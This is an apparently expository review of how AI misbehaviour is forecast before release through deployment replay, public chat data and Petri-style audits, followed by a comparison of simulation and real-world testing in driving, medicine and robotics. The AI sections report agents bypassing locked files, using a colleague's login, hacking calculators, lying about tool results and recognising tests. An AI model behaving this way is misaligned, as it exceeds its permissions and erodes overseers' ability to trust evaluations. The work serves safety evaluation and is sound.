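The two methods disagreed on only five of the 13 large changes, and replay was right each time. Three of those five concerned extremism, where the Challenging Prompts produced no violations from any of the models and so predicted no change, which counts as a wrong answer. A larger set of difficult prompts might have done better, so replay's lead of 12 correct predictions to 7 is encouraging but rests on few cases.

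Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the logarithms of the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. Any method will have a high correlation if it captures that some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay, compared with about 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates unchanged.

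A stricter comparison scores each forecast by how surprising it makes the real result. If the forecast rate is p and the grader finds K cases in N real replies, the loss is

L(p) = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N.

For GPT-5.4, replay had a lower (better) loss than the unchanged rates for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average loss was slightly higher. There was no evidence of an overall improvement (p = 0.66).

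That average depends heavily on two kinds of misbehaviour. For invented facts, replay forecast 127 cases per 100,000 replies, against 268 for GPT-5.2 and a real rate of 322. Replay would have had the lower average loss if this category were excluded. But it would have looked much worse without false statements about tools, where its forecast of 198 was very close to the real rate, which had risen from 65 to 207.

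Replay came closer to the real GPT-5.4 rate than assuming no change did for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Assuming no change naturally works well when rates change little. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change a lot, so they can't use this split to decide which forecast to trust.

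Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 had been released by then, but they say no one on the team had yet looked at the real rates used to check the forecasts. Later they corrected two errors in the comparison figures. The table gives the p-values for an overall improvement at each stage.

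| Stage | Against unchanged rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, real rates still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts that OpenAI made before release therefore didn't significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 isn't confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. Publishing all three stages was a good decision, because a reader who saw only the middle row would think the method much better established than it is.

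### Environment error and prompt error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

To find out why forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. This splits the ratio of the forecast to the real rate into two parts:

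r(5.4 → 5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2)/r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4)/r(5.4)].

The first bracket is the prompt error, where the model and replay system are the same and only the source of the conversations differs. The second bracket is the environment error, where the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference must come mainly from the replay system. These errors can cancel out. For example, if old conversations double the forecast and the replay system halves it, the forecast will be right by luck.

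The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect replay system, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have caused at least an eightfold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies through different software from the product's, a problem they have since fixed.

If that is correct, future forecasts should improve considerably. But the small prompt errors come from one pair of successive models, released a few months apart. If a new version added the ability to book flights or control a computer, people would use it differently, and conversations with the old version would predict its behaviour less accurately.

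### What replay can miss

Replay is hardest when the assistant uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to read files, run programs or contact servers, and the results depend on systems that have changed since the recording. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems would risk the damage the test is meant to forecast. So another language model has to simulate the tools' responses, which makes this part of the test synthetic.

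Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. They gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judge model then tried to pick the real ending of each session from a real and a simulated one. It chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time when the simulating model had these resources, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 11.6% of the time when it didn't.

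A simulated tool response can look realistic and still be wrong. If the simulator reports that a test passed when the real program would have crashed, the agent never gets the chance to hide the crash. When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions with simulated tools, its misbehaviour rates were similar to the real ones, which is somewhat reassuring. The study gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 on this kind of work but doesn't compare them with later results.

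Replays can also miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. By the rule of three, even a million harmless replies would only rule out rates above about three per million. The search for unknown kinds of misbehaviour is even less sensitive. Williams and colleagues assume that it finds any kind that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, which lets them rule out new kinds more common than about one in 35,000. Their main evidence is that the search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release.

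OpenAI tested its own method on its own models, with its own models as graders. If the grader misses a kind of deception in both the replayed and the real conversations, both measured rates will be too low and the forecast will still appear accurate. Registering the forecasts publicly limited how far the team could adjust them afterwards, but nobody outside the company can repeat the study without the private conversations.

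### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish what they wrote. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the misbehaviour rates with those in private ChatGPT traffic.

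The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.65. For 95% of the forecasts, the real rate was within a factor of about 11, so if the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. That is too imprecise for most decisions about a single model. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from recent private traffic were wrong by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for forecasts from WildChat.

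WildChat did contain some information about how the models differ. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models separately for each kind of misbehaviour, to remove the effect of some kinds always being common. The rankings from WildChat had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with those from real traffic. Replaying the old conversations also led GPT-5.1 to use its browser as a calculator about as often as it did in real use, although none of the models in the original conversations had done this.

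Forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tool results. Sheahan and Carroll report that these errors were about 37 times those for the other kinds. The exact ratio is hard to interpret. It must be on a different scale from their other averages, because the average error for all eight kinds of dishonesty, including these six, was a factor of only 3.6. One would still expect worse forecasts for these six kinds, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

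### Why WildChat and Petri rank models alike

Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, an automated tool for testing models with synthetic scenarios. The tester gives an auditor model a short description of a situation. The auditor plays the user and invents the tool responses, while the tested model acts as the assistant. A third model judges the transcript. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, and *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures against evaluation awareness.

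For this comparison, 15 models from four companies answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and an OpenAI model judged whether each reply was misaligned in any way, without a fixed list of faults. Published Petri results covered 11 of the 15 models. The WildChat and Petri rankings of those 11 had a Spearman correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This agreement is surprising because Petri's scenarios involve deception, escaping oversight and other serious matters, while WildChat records ordinary chatbot use, mostly in brief conversations.

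Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't claim to know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal something general about a model that also determines its behaviour in dangerous situations. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or agreeing too readily, in which case both tests measure general quality.

The second explanation seems more likely. Newer models generally did better on both tests, which by itself would make the rankings similar. Comparing models of the same age and general ability would help separate the explanations, as would comparing WildChat with Petri's results on its most dangerous scenarios alone. The data are also uncertain, because Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the models' names in the Petri results from their release dates, and an OpenAI judge might score OpenAI's models too highly.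 Using an older OpenAI model as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but both judges could share the same bias.

### Situations that real traffic rarely contains

Written scenarios can put a model in situations that a sample of ordinary conversations is unlikely to include. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In its scenarios, written for the UK AI Security Institute, the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. Its task might be to make another model less inclined to preserve itself, and it has opportunities to do the work badly on purpose. Waiting for such sabotage to appear in real traffic would be slow, and it might already have done damage by then.

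The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though two of the Claude models often openly refused to do the work. They acknowledge that a model might behave well only because it suspects a test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%.

OpenAI's announcement of its replay method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes replay as complementary to targeted tests and to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A written scenario can show that a model is capable of a dangerous action under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions occur.

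### Unrealistic tasks and unrealistic environments

A model might suspect that it is being tested because the task is strange or because the surroundings look fake. Souly and colleagues separated these two causes. They used a language model to summarise the tasks from real sessions in which the institute's staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They then recreated the tasks in a simulated environment built on Petri, with a realistic system prompt and tools. Because the tasks were the same, a model could tell the real and simulated sessions apart only by the environment.

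The Claude models that Souly and colleagues tested could hardly tell simulated sessions from real ones. When shown one of each, the best model picked out the simulation 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. But the models could still recognise as tests the sabotage scenarios run in the same environment, often because the situation was sensitive. The researchers think some of this recognition may be unavoidable. It also undermines the test less, because a model given the same sensitive task in real use might be just as suspicious.

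Later work suggests that the environment problem isn't solved. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a realism win rate, which is how often a judge considers a simulated transcript more realistic than a real one. The judge was usually another copy of the tested model. Each simulation started from the first message of one of 50 real coding sessions and was compared with the original session. With the best single technique, the win rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were still below 20%. These models are newer than those at the institute and the measures differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from models getting better at spotting simulations.

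The table shows attempts to improve Petri's realism on its usual kinds of scenario.

| Change to Petri | Tested model | Win rate before | Win rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real system prompts, tools and code | Average over models | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| Repeated criticism and revision of the auditor's messages | Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Same | Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| Same | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
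| Same | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The figures in the top row come from *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), and the others come from Ahlqvist and colleagues. Realistic messages alone may not be enough to make a whole conversation realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a forum post, describes giving the auditor a tool that writes more natural user messages. The tool made single messages harder to tell from real ones, but not whole conversations, because the way the story developed and the harmful scenario still looked artificial.

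It is less clear whether realism changes what the tests find. Kissane and colleagues tested for cheating on coding tasks and found that the rate didn't change significantly when the simulation became more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that in more realistic tests, concerning behaviour increased for three models but decreased for GPT-5.5. We can't attribute either change simply to the models being less suspicious, because the auditor had also changed the situations. The original tests often provoked GPT-5.5 into drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, by giving it a blunt order to ignore wrongdoing and nobody to consult. The more realistic versions left out this combination.

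The easiest way to make a dangerous scenario more realistic is to make it less dangerous. A judge scored how closely each test followed its original description, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.5, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 as the tests became more realistic. Realism also improved in tests that stayed close to their descriptions, so drift doesn't explain all of the gains. Still, testers should report both realism and closeness to the original description.

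### Continuing a real session with a written scenario

Researchers can also combine the two kinds of test. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 public coding sessions, cut each one partway through and had an auditor continue it towards a chosen situation. In one scenario, the user only asks questions, so the model has no reason to change any files. In another, the model needs to edit a locked file. In a third, the model's login fails and a colleague's login details are in a nearby file.

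The judge gave these continuations a realism win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the real sessions they came from and 0.29 for scenarios that Petri built from scratch. In 900 continuations, no model said outright that it was in a test, and five seemed unsure.

However, the realism comparison used only ten of the sessions, and the judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a fairly cheap model. The choice of judge matters a lot. In one experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, ordinary Petri transcripts had a win rate of 66% when the small Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the tested model and the judge, and 3% with the much stronger Opus 4.7. A stronger judge might therefore find differences that DeepSeek V4 Flash missed.

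The method revealed behaviour that replaying a single reply could easily miss. All three tested models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, got around the locked file in 87–94% of sessions. The models might have mistaken the lock for a fault that needed fixing, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with an explicit project rule against changing locked files. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra then stopped getting around the lock completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions.

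The auditor steered every session towards the problem, so these percentages don't forecast how often such things happen in real use. The models used the colleague's login in only 1–6% of sessions, but the steering failed in some of the others, where the models never came across the login details. To measure how often a model doesn't use the login when it could, the tester would have to count only the sessions in which it found those details.

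## How is testing divided between simulation and the field in driving, medicine and robotics?

Engineers call a test closed-loop when the system's actions change its later inputs. If a self-driving car brakes too late, it ends up somewhere else on the road, which changes what its sensors record next. A recording can't change in response to the system's actions, so developers of cars and robots have to run closed-loop tests in the real world or in a simulation. A model that reads X-rays generally doesn't affect the next image it receives, so its developer can test it on images that hospitals already have.

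### How far a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how much test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are reliable. Their benchmark was the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, so that R = 1 − F is the chance of avoiding one. If the miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without a fatal failure is Rⁿ. To have confidence C that the rate is no higher than F, the developer needs a failure-free distance so long that a car with rate F would manage it with probability only 1 − C:

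Rⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R).

With C = 0.95 and R = 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n is about 275 million miles, and the rule of three gives the same answer. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, the developer would have to observe (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years, and safer cars would take even longer.

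Road testing is more practical for less serious failures. The benchmark for reported injuries was 77 per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough, which the fleet could drive in about two months. Kalra and Paddock treat such figures as lower bounds because real cars will have some failures.

The result also applies only to roads and weather like those in the test. If the developer changes the software during those 12.5 years, the earlier miles may no longer count in full.

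### Rare and dangerous scenes

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every 100,000 miles of city driving. To show that its car hits the child in fewer than one in 1,000 of these encounters, a developer needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a collision, which would take about 300 million miles on real roads. A simulator can run 3,000 versions of the scene in parallel, with different speeds, vans and lighting, without endangering anyone.

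To turn such results into a failure rate per mile, the developer multiplies the chance of failing in each scene by the number of times a car meets that scene per mile, then adds the products. The scene frequencies have to come from data on real roads. Here the van scene could contribute up to 1/100,000 × 1/1,000, or one collision per 100 million miles.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses simple statistical models to compare testing by scenario with testing by mile, and finds that neither is better in every case. A good list of dangerous scenarios saves a lot of driving, but ordinary miles can reveal a danger that isn't on the list.

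The simulator can also be wrong. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, describes two ways this misleads developers. A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, because the car passes tests that it would fail on the road. A simulator can also raise false alarms, so engineers spend time fixing failures that would never happen in a real car.

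### The same tests on a track

A developer can find out how often a simulator makes these errors by running the same test cases in simulation and on a closed track. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) did this with a full-size car at a test site in California. The researchers scanned the site and built a digital copy of it. In the test scene, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian started, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she hesitated.

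Researchers simulated 1,294 versions of a scenario with a car and a pedestrian, and counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the two came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2% were unsafe. They then chose seven versions to repeat on a track, using a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Versions chosen | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
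| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe versions | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator helped find dangerous situations. Only 2% of the simulated versions were unsafe, so a tester choosing versions at random would have spent most of the day on uneventful runs. Track time was scarce because eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

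There is weaker evidence that a simulated pass means the real car is safe. The car was safe in 14 of the 15 track runs (93.3%) that the simulator predicted would be safe. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the share of unsafe runs is about 0.2% to 32%. In the other run, a near miss, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

Even a small rate of false confidence matters when the simulator passes almost everything. Out of 1,000 versions, the simulator would pass 980 and fail 20. If one in 15 of the passes were unsafe on the track, that would be about 65 unsafe versions, compared with about 12 among the fails, so most of the unsafe versions would be ones the simulator had passed. One in 15 is probably too high, because most of the track runs for simulated passes used versions close to the unsafe ones, but the study has too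 few runs to give a better figure.

Some of the disagreement came from the track, where a person started the pedestrian dummy by hand after a countdown, so it didn't always set off at the planned moment. The researchers worked out the actual timings from the recordings and simulated those, running each simulation five times because the same settings can lead to different results. A tester who simulated only the planned timings might blame the simulator for a difference that the track equipment caused. The car's software and the simulator are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current software and simulators.

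### A robot car that fails in different places

Researchers can run more matched tests with a small robot, which does little damage when it crashes. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two driving systems on a small car that drove round indoor tracks and avoided obstacles. The end-to-end system is a neural network that turns camera pictures directly into steering and speed. The modular system detects obstacles with a depth sensor, plans a path and follows it.

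Each system drove under up to four conditions. In full simulation, both the car and its surroundings were digital. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car moved but its sensor data came from the simulator. In mixed reality, the real car used its real sensors, and software added virtual objects to their data. The fourth condition was an ordinary real-world test. On an easy course, neither system failed under any condition. The table gives the failures on a harder course and in a second room with an unfamiliar background.

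| System and course | Full simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-to-end, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, second room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the harder course, the modular system did better than the end-to-end system in simulation, but it failed half of its real runs while the end-to-end system failed none. In the second room, the two systems performed the same in simulation, but the end-to-end system failed every real run.

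The simulator also overestimated the end-to-end system's failures on the harder course and underestimated them in the second room. The developers had trained this system on real camera pictures from the first room, so the overestimate probably arose because rendered pictures differed from the training pictures. The real background in the second room differed from them too, and Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator missed the effect because its visuals didn't change. A single correction, such as adding a fixed number of failures to each simulated result, couldn't fix both errors.

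These samples are small. By Fisher's exact test, the difference between five failures in five runs and none in five is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.008). The evidence is weaker for four failures in eight against none in eight (p ≈ 0.08) and for three in three against none in three (p = 0.10). All the real tests used one car in two rooms.

To find out why the modular system failed, the researchers gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles, so it no longer had to detect them. Its real-world failures fell from four in eight to none in eight, and the average divergence between its simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25. The simulator was therefore a fairly good test of planning and steering on this course, and the errors came mainly from what the sensors detected.

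The simulated car turned more tightly than the real one, though. Its average turning radius was 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real car's was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 to the right. The simulator's developers had apparently assumed symmetrical steering. Checking only right turns would have missed most of the error.

Mixed reality matched the real failures best, but it is the closest of the three to a real test. It uses the real car, room and sensors, so each run takes as long as a real one. Its main advantage is that the car can hit a virtual obstacle without damage. Success with a small car also doesn't show that the method works for a full-size one, as the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues points out about scaled-down vehicles in general.

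### Matching the check to the claim

Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that a simulator adequate for testing how a car plans its route may be unsuitable for testing how it perceives the road, because simulated reflections and materials look different from real ones. They also said that simplified scenes can leave out objects that turn out to matter.

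The 2026 review divides a driving test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensors, the estimate of the car's own position, the car's movement, and the computer with its driving software. This is more informative than calling a whole test "simulated" or "real". For instance, vehicle-in-the-loop testing in the robot study used real car movement but simulated sensor data, and the end-to-end system still produced five false alarms out of five.

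Of the 235 studies, 94% report a way of measuring the gap between simulation and the real world or validating a method for reducing it, but only 61 (26%) use more than one family of measures, such as how similar the sensor data are, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves and whether the outcome is safe. Making simulated pictures look more like photographs may well help, but testers have to compare passes and failures in simulation and the real world to show that a car will pass and fail the same tests in both.

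### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must support its case with simulation, track tests and real-world trials. It must also show that its virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, and that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human.

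The package contains two texts, a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals. The UN Regulation will take longer to enter into force than the roughly one month UN News expected for the new framework. Under a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries in the agreement have six months to object. The regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, and it will enter into force the same day. As of October 2026, it is therefore still a draft.

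Neither text relies mainly on fixed pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft Global Technical Regulation, describes a "safety assurance" approach in place of stated performance figures. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, with regular internal and external audits, that covers the vehicle from development until after its release. It must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the system can safely handle the whole task of driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, *ADS* (2026).

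This lets manufacturers choose suitable tests, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever assesses the safety case, including whether a simulator is credible for the claim being made. A proposed amendment from June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would help by requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For the robot car, such a document could have recorded that the simulator was suitable for testing path planning but not obstacle detection.

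An earlier UN regulation, also published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. It similarly separates the two kinds of evidence, with one annex specifying physical tests and another setting out principles for assessing the credibility of virtual ones.

The new rules also require manufacturers to monitor and report on their vehicles' performance after release. This monitoring can finally provide evidence about very rare failures. If 10,000 cars each drive 50,000 miles a year, they cover 275 million miles in less than seven months. But the public is already sharing the road with them by then, so the tests before release still have to justify that risk.

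### Hospital archives and simulated patients

Medicine depends less on simulation to test models that read images. Hospitals keep X-rays and scans together with the diagnoses, so a developer can test a model on thousands of real cases without affecting any patient. For external validation, the developer uses cases from hospitals that supplied no training data. The pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues studied did clearly worse in external validation in Indiana than on new patients from its training hospitals.

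A test on stored images still leaves out the doctor. If radiologists look less carefully because the model has found nothing, they may miss a tumour they would otherwise have seen. This is a closed loop much like the one in driving, and only a study of doctors working with the model can measure it.

Testers know the right answer for a simulated image with certainty, whereas an archived mammogram may contain a small tumour that the radiologist overlooked. The mammography project M-SYNTH, for example, builds a digital breast, puts a lump of known size in it and calculates the X-ray image that a scanner would produce. The tester can also put the same lump in denser tissue to create a matched pair of images, which no real patient could provide.

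Suppose a model finds 95% of simulated 10-millimetre lumps and 60% of simulated 5-millimetre lumps. Before applying these figures to patients, the developer should check the model on real mammograms with confirmed lumps of both sizes. If the simulated tissue is too smooth, small lumps will stand out more than they do in real breasts, and the 60% figure will be too high.

A thousand pictures of ten digital breasts are still a sample of ten, just as they would be with ten real patients. A good score also means less if the developer trained the model on pictures from the same simulator.

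### Simulated nights and real airports

Developers can also use simulation only for training and keep the real data for the test. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) did this with a model that finds runways in pictures from an aircraft's camera. They had few real pictures, and collecting more in bad conditions can be dangerous, so they used a commercial flight simulator to make daytime and night-time pictures of 199 airports.

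The researchers tested on 200 real daytime and 200 real night-time pictures from eight other airports. They kept these airports out of all the training data, although the simulator could have rendered them too. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the model finds the runway and outlines it accurately.

| Training pictures | Real daytime test | Real night-time test |
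| --- | --- | --- |
| Real, daytime only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |

The model trained on both real daytime pictures and simulated ones did much better at night than the model trained only on real daytime pictures, although neither had seen a real night-time picture. Because the test pictures were real, the first model can't have done better by recognising the simulator's style.

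The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from simulating night. The real training pictures covered only 19 airports, so the simulated ones also added many more runways. Adding simulated daytime pictures alone raised the daytime score to 65.3, which suggests that this variety helped. Chigot and colleagues don't report a night-time score for that model, which would have separated the effect of simulating night from that of adding runways. The 400 test pictures also cover only eight airports, so the results for airports in general are less certain than the number of pictures might suggest.

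### What must be shown before a simulated result counts

In all three fields, the developer has to show that the simulator produces the same result as real-world testing for the particular claim, and the difficulty is getting enough real cases to compare. In medicine, an archive may already contain hundreds of suitable scans. A robotics team can repeat a run in minutes, but the robot car example shows that the team should compare simulated and real results separately for each kind of control system. In driving, each real run matched to a simulation requires a track, a crew and a car, and some of the most important scenes are too dangerous to stage with people.

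The number of real comparisons limits what any amount of simulation can prove. The system can fail in reality either where the simulator predicted a failure or where it predicted a pass, so

chance of real failure ≤ chance of simulated failure + chance that the simulator passes a case that fails in reality.

Suppose the car passes all 3,000 simulated versions of the scene with the child and the van. With 95% confidence, its chance of failing in simulation is below 0.1%. The developer then repeats 60 randomly chosen versions on a track with a dummy, and the car passes those too. With 95% confidence, the simulator wrongly passes at most about 5% of cases. Together, the two results support a failure rate below about 5.1%, and another million simulations would lower that bound only to about 5%.

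To bring the second part down to 0.1% as well, the developer would need about 3,000 track runs without a failure. At 25 runs a day, that would take 120 days for a single scene. The developer could instead check the simulator's parts separately, for example by comparing its camera images and braking distances with those of the real car. This takes far fewer staged encounters, but the developer then has to argue that parts that are accurate separately also give accurate results together.

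## How can synthetic and real data be combined in one estimate?

To predict the roadside model's error rate over a whole winter, the city can combine synthetic tests of the model in fog with real records of how often there is fog.

### Weighting each condition by how often it occurs

Write e(z) for the error rate on synthetic pictures of condition z, and p(z) for how often real records show that condition. As with the city's random sample, the overall error rate is

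R = Σ p(z) · e(z), summed over all conditions z.

Suppose 5% of the city's pictures are foggy and 10% come from tilted cameras. The table shows R for two cases, using the four error rates from the earlier example. Fog and tilt are independent in the first case, and fog occurs only at tilted cameras in the second.

| Condition | Error rate | Frequency if independent | Adds to R | Frequency if fog occurs only at tilted cameras | Adds to R |
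| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, level | 4% | 85.5% | 3.42 | 90% | 3.60 |
| Clear, tilted | 6% | 9.5% | 0.57 | 5% | 0.30 |
| Fog, level | 10% | 4.5% | 0.45 | 0% | 0 |
| Fog, tilted | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15 | 5% | 1.50 |
| Total | | 100% | 4.59% | 100% | 5.40% |

Fog and tilt are equally common in both cases, but R differs by 0.8 points. We can write the same sum in percentage points as

R = 4 + 6 · P(fog) + 2 · P(tilt) + 18 · P(fog and tilt).

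The last term is there because fog and tilt interact. This means the city needs to know how often the two occur together, not just how common each is by itself. To count that, it has to match a weather record with a list of leaning poles by place and time.

The calculation also assumes that the list of factors is complete and that the synthetic pictures are realistic, and its result would not show if either assumption were wrong. If spiders' webs cover 2% of the lenses and add 30 percentage points to the error rate on those cameras, the true R is 0.6 points higher than the total in the table. If the model gets 20% of real foggy pictures from level cameras wrong instead of 10%, the first total should be 0.45 points higher.

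### Estimating the frequencies

Reliability engineers use the term "operational profile" for how often each kind of input occurs in use. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divided the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimated the error rate in each and weighted those rates by the cells' frequencies. Their demonstration used points in a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. A similar grid over every pixel of a photograph would be impossibly large, so a tester working with pictures has to use broader conditions such as fog.

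They also give a formula for the uncertainty. If the estimates of p and e are all independent of one another, then

Var(R) = Σ [e² · Var(p) + p² · Var(e) + Var(p) · Var(e)].

Suppose the tester measures each of the four error rates on 1,000 separate synthetic pictures and takes the frequencies from 1,000 randomly chosen moments. The standard error of R is then about 0.5 points. (The frequencies aren't independent, because they have to add up to 100%, but this makes little difference here.) Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the clear pictures taken by level cameras, because they are so common. The city has plenty of real pictures of this kind, so it could measure the error rate on these with real data and use synthetic pictures only for the rarer conditions.

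A short record may not contain the rare conditions at all. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on systems built from several language models, handles this with a statistical model that gives each frequency a range. For a condition that occurs m times in M records, the range is from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number that the analyst chooses beforehand. With s = 2 and no foggy pictures from tilted cameras among 100 records, the range is 0% to about 2%. At the top of this range, the condition would add 0.6 points to R.

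The assumed frequencies matter most when a system is much better at some tasks than at others. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 10% of a user's questions resemble the harder test, a weighted average gives 87% accuracy, and if 90% do, it gives 59%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) compared mixes like these and found that the choice of mix had much less effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did about equally well on both tests. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that these mixes were illustrations and that nobody had measured them in real use.

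### Generating more cases for small groups

Fog has a known effect on a picture, so a programmer can write a filter that adds it. A programmer can't write a similar filter to make the patient in a hospital record 20 years older, because older patients also tend to differ in their illnesses and treatment. A generator fitted to real records can learn how age, illness and treatment vary together, then produce more cases for a group that has few real ones.

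van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, introduced a method of this kind called 3S Testing. The tester fits a generator to the real test set, asks it for many cases from the chosen group and runs the model on them. The generator also supplies the correct answer for each case. This is riskier than adding fog to a labelled photograph, because a generator that gets the link between symptoms and outcomes wrong will mark correct predictions as errors.

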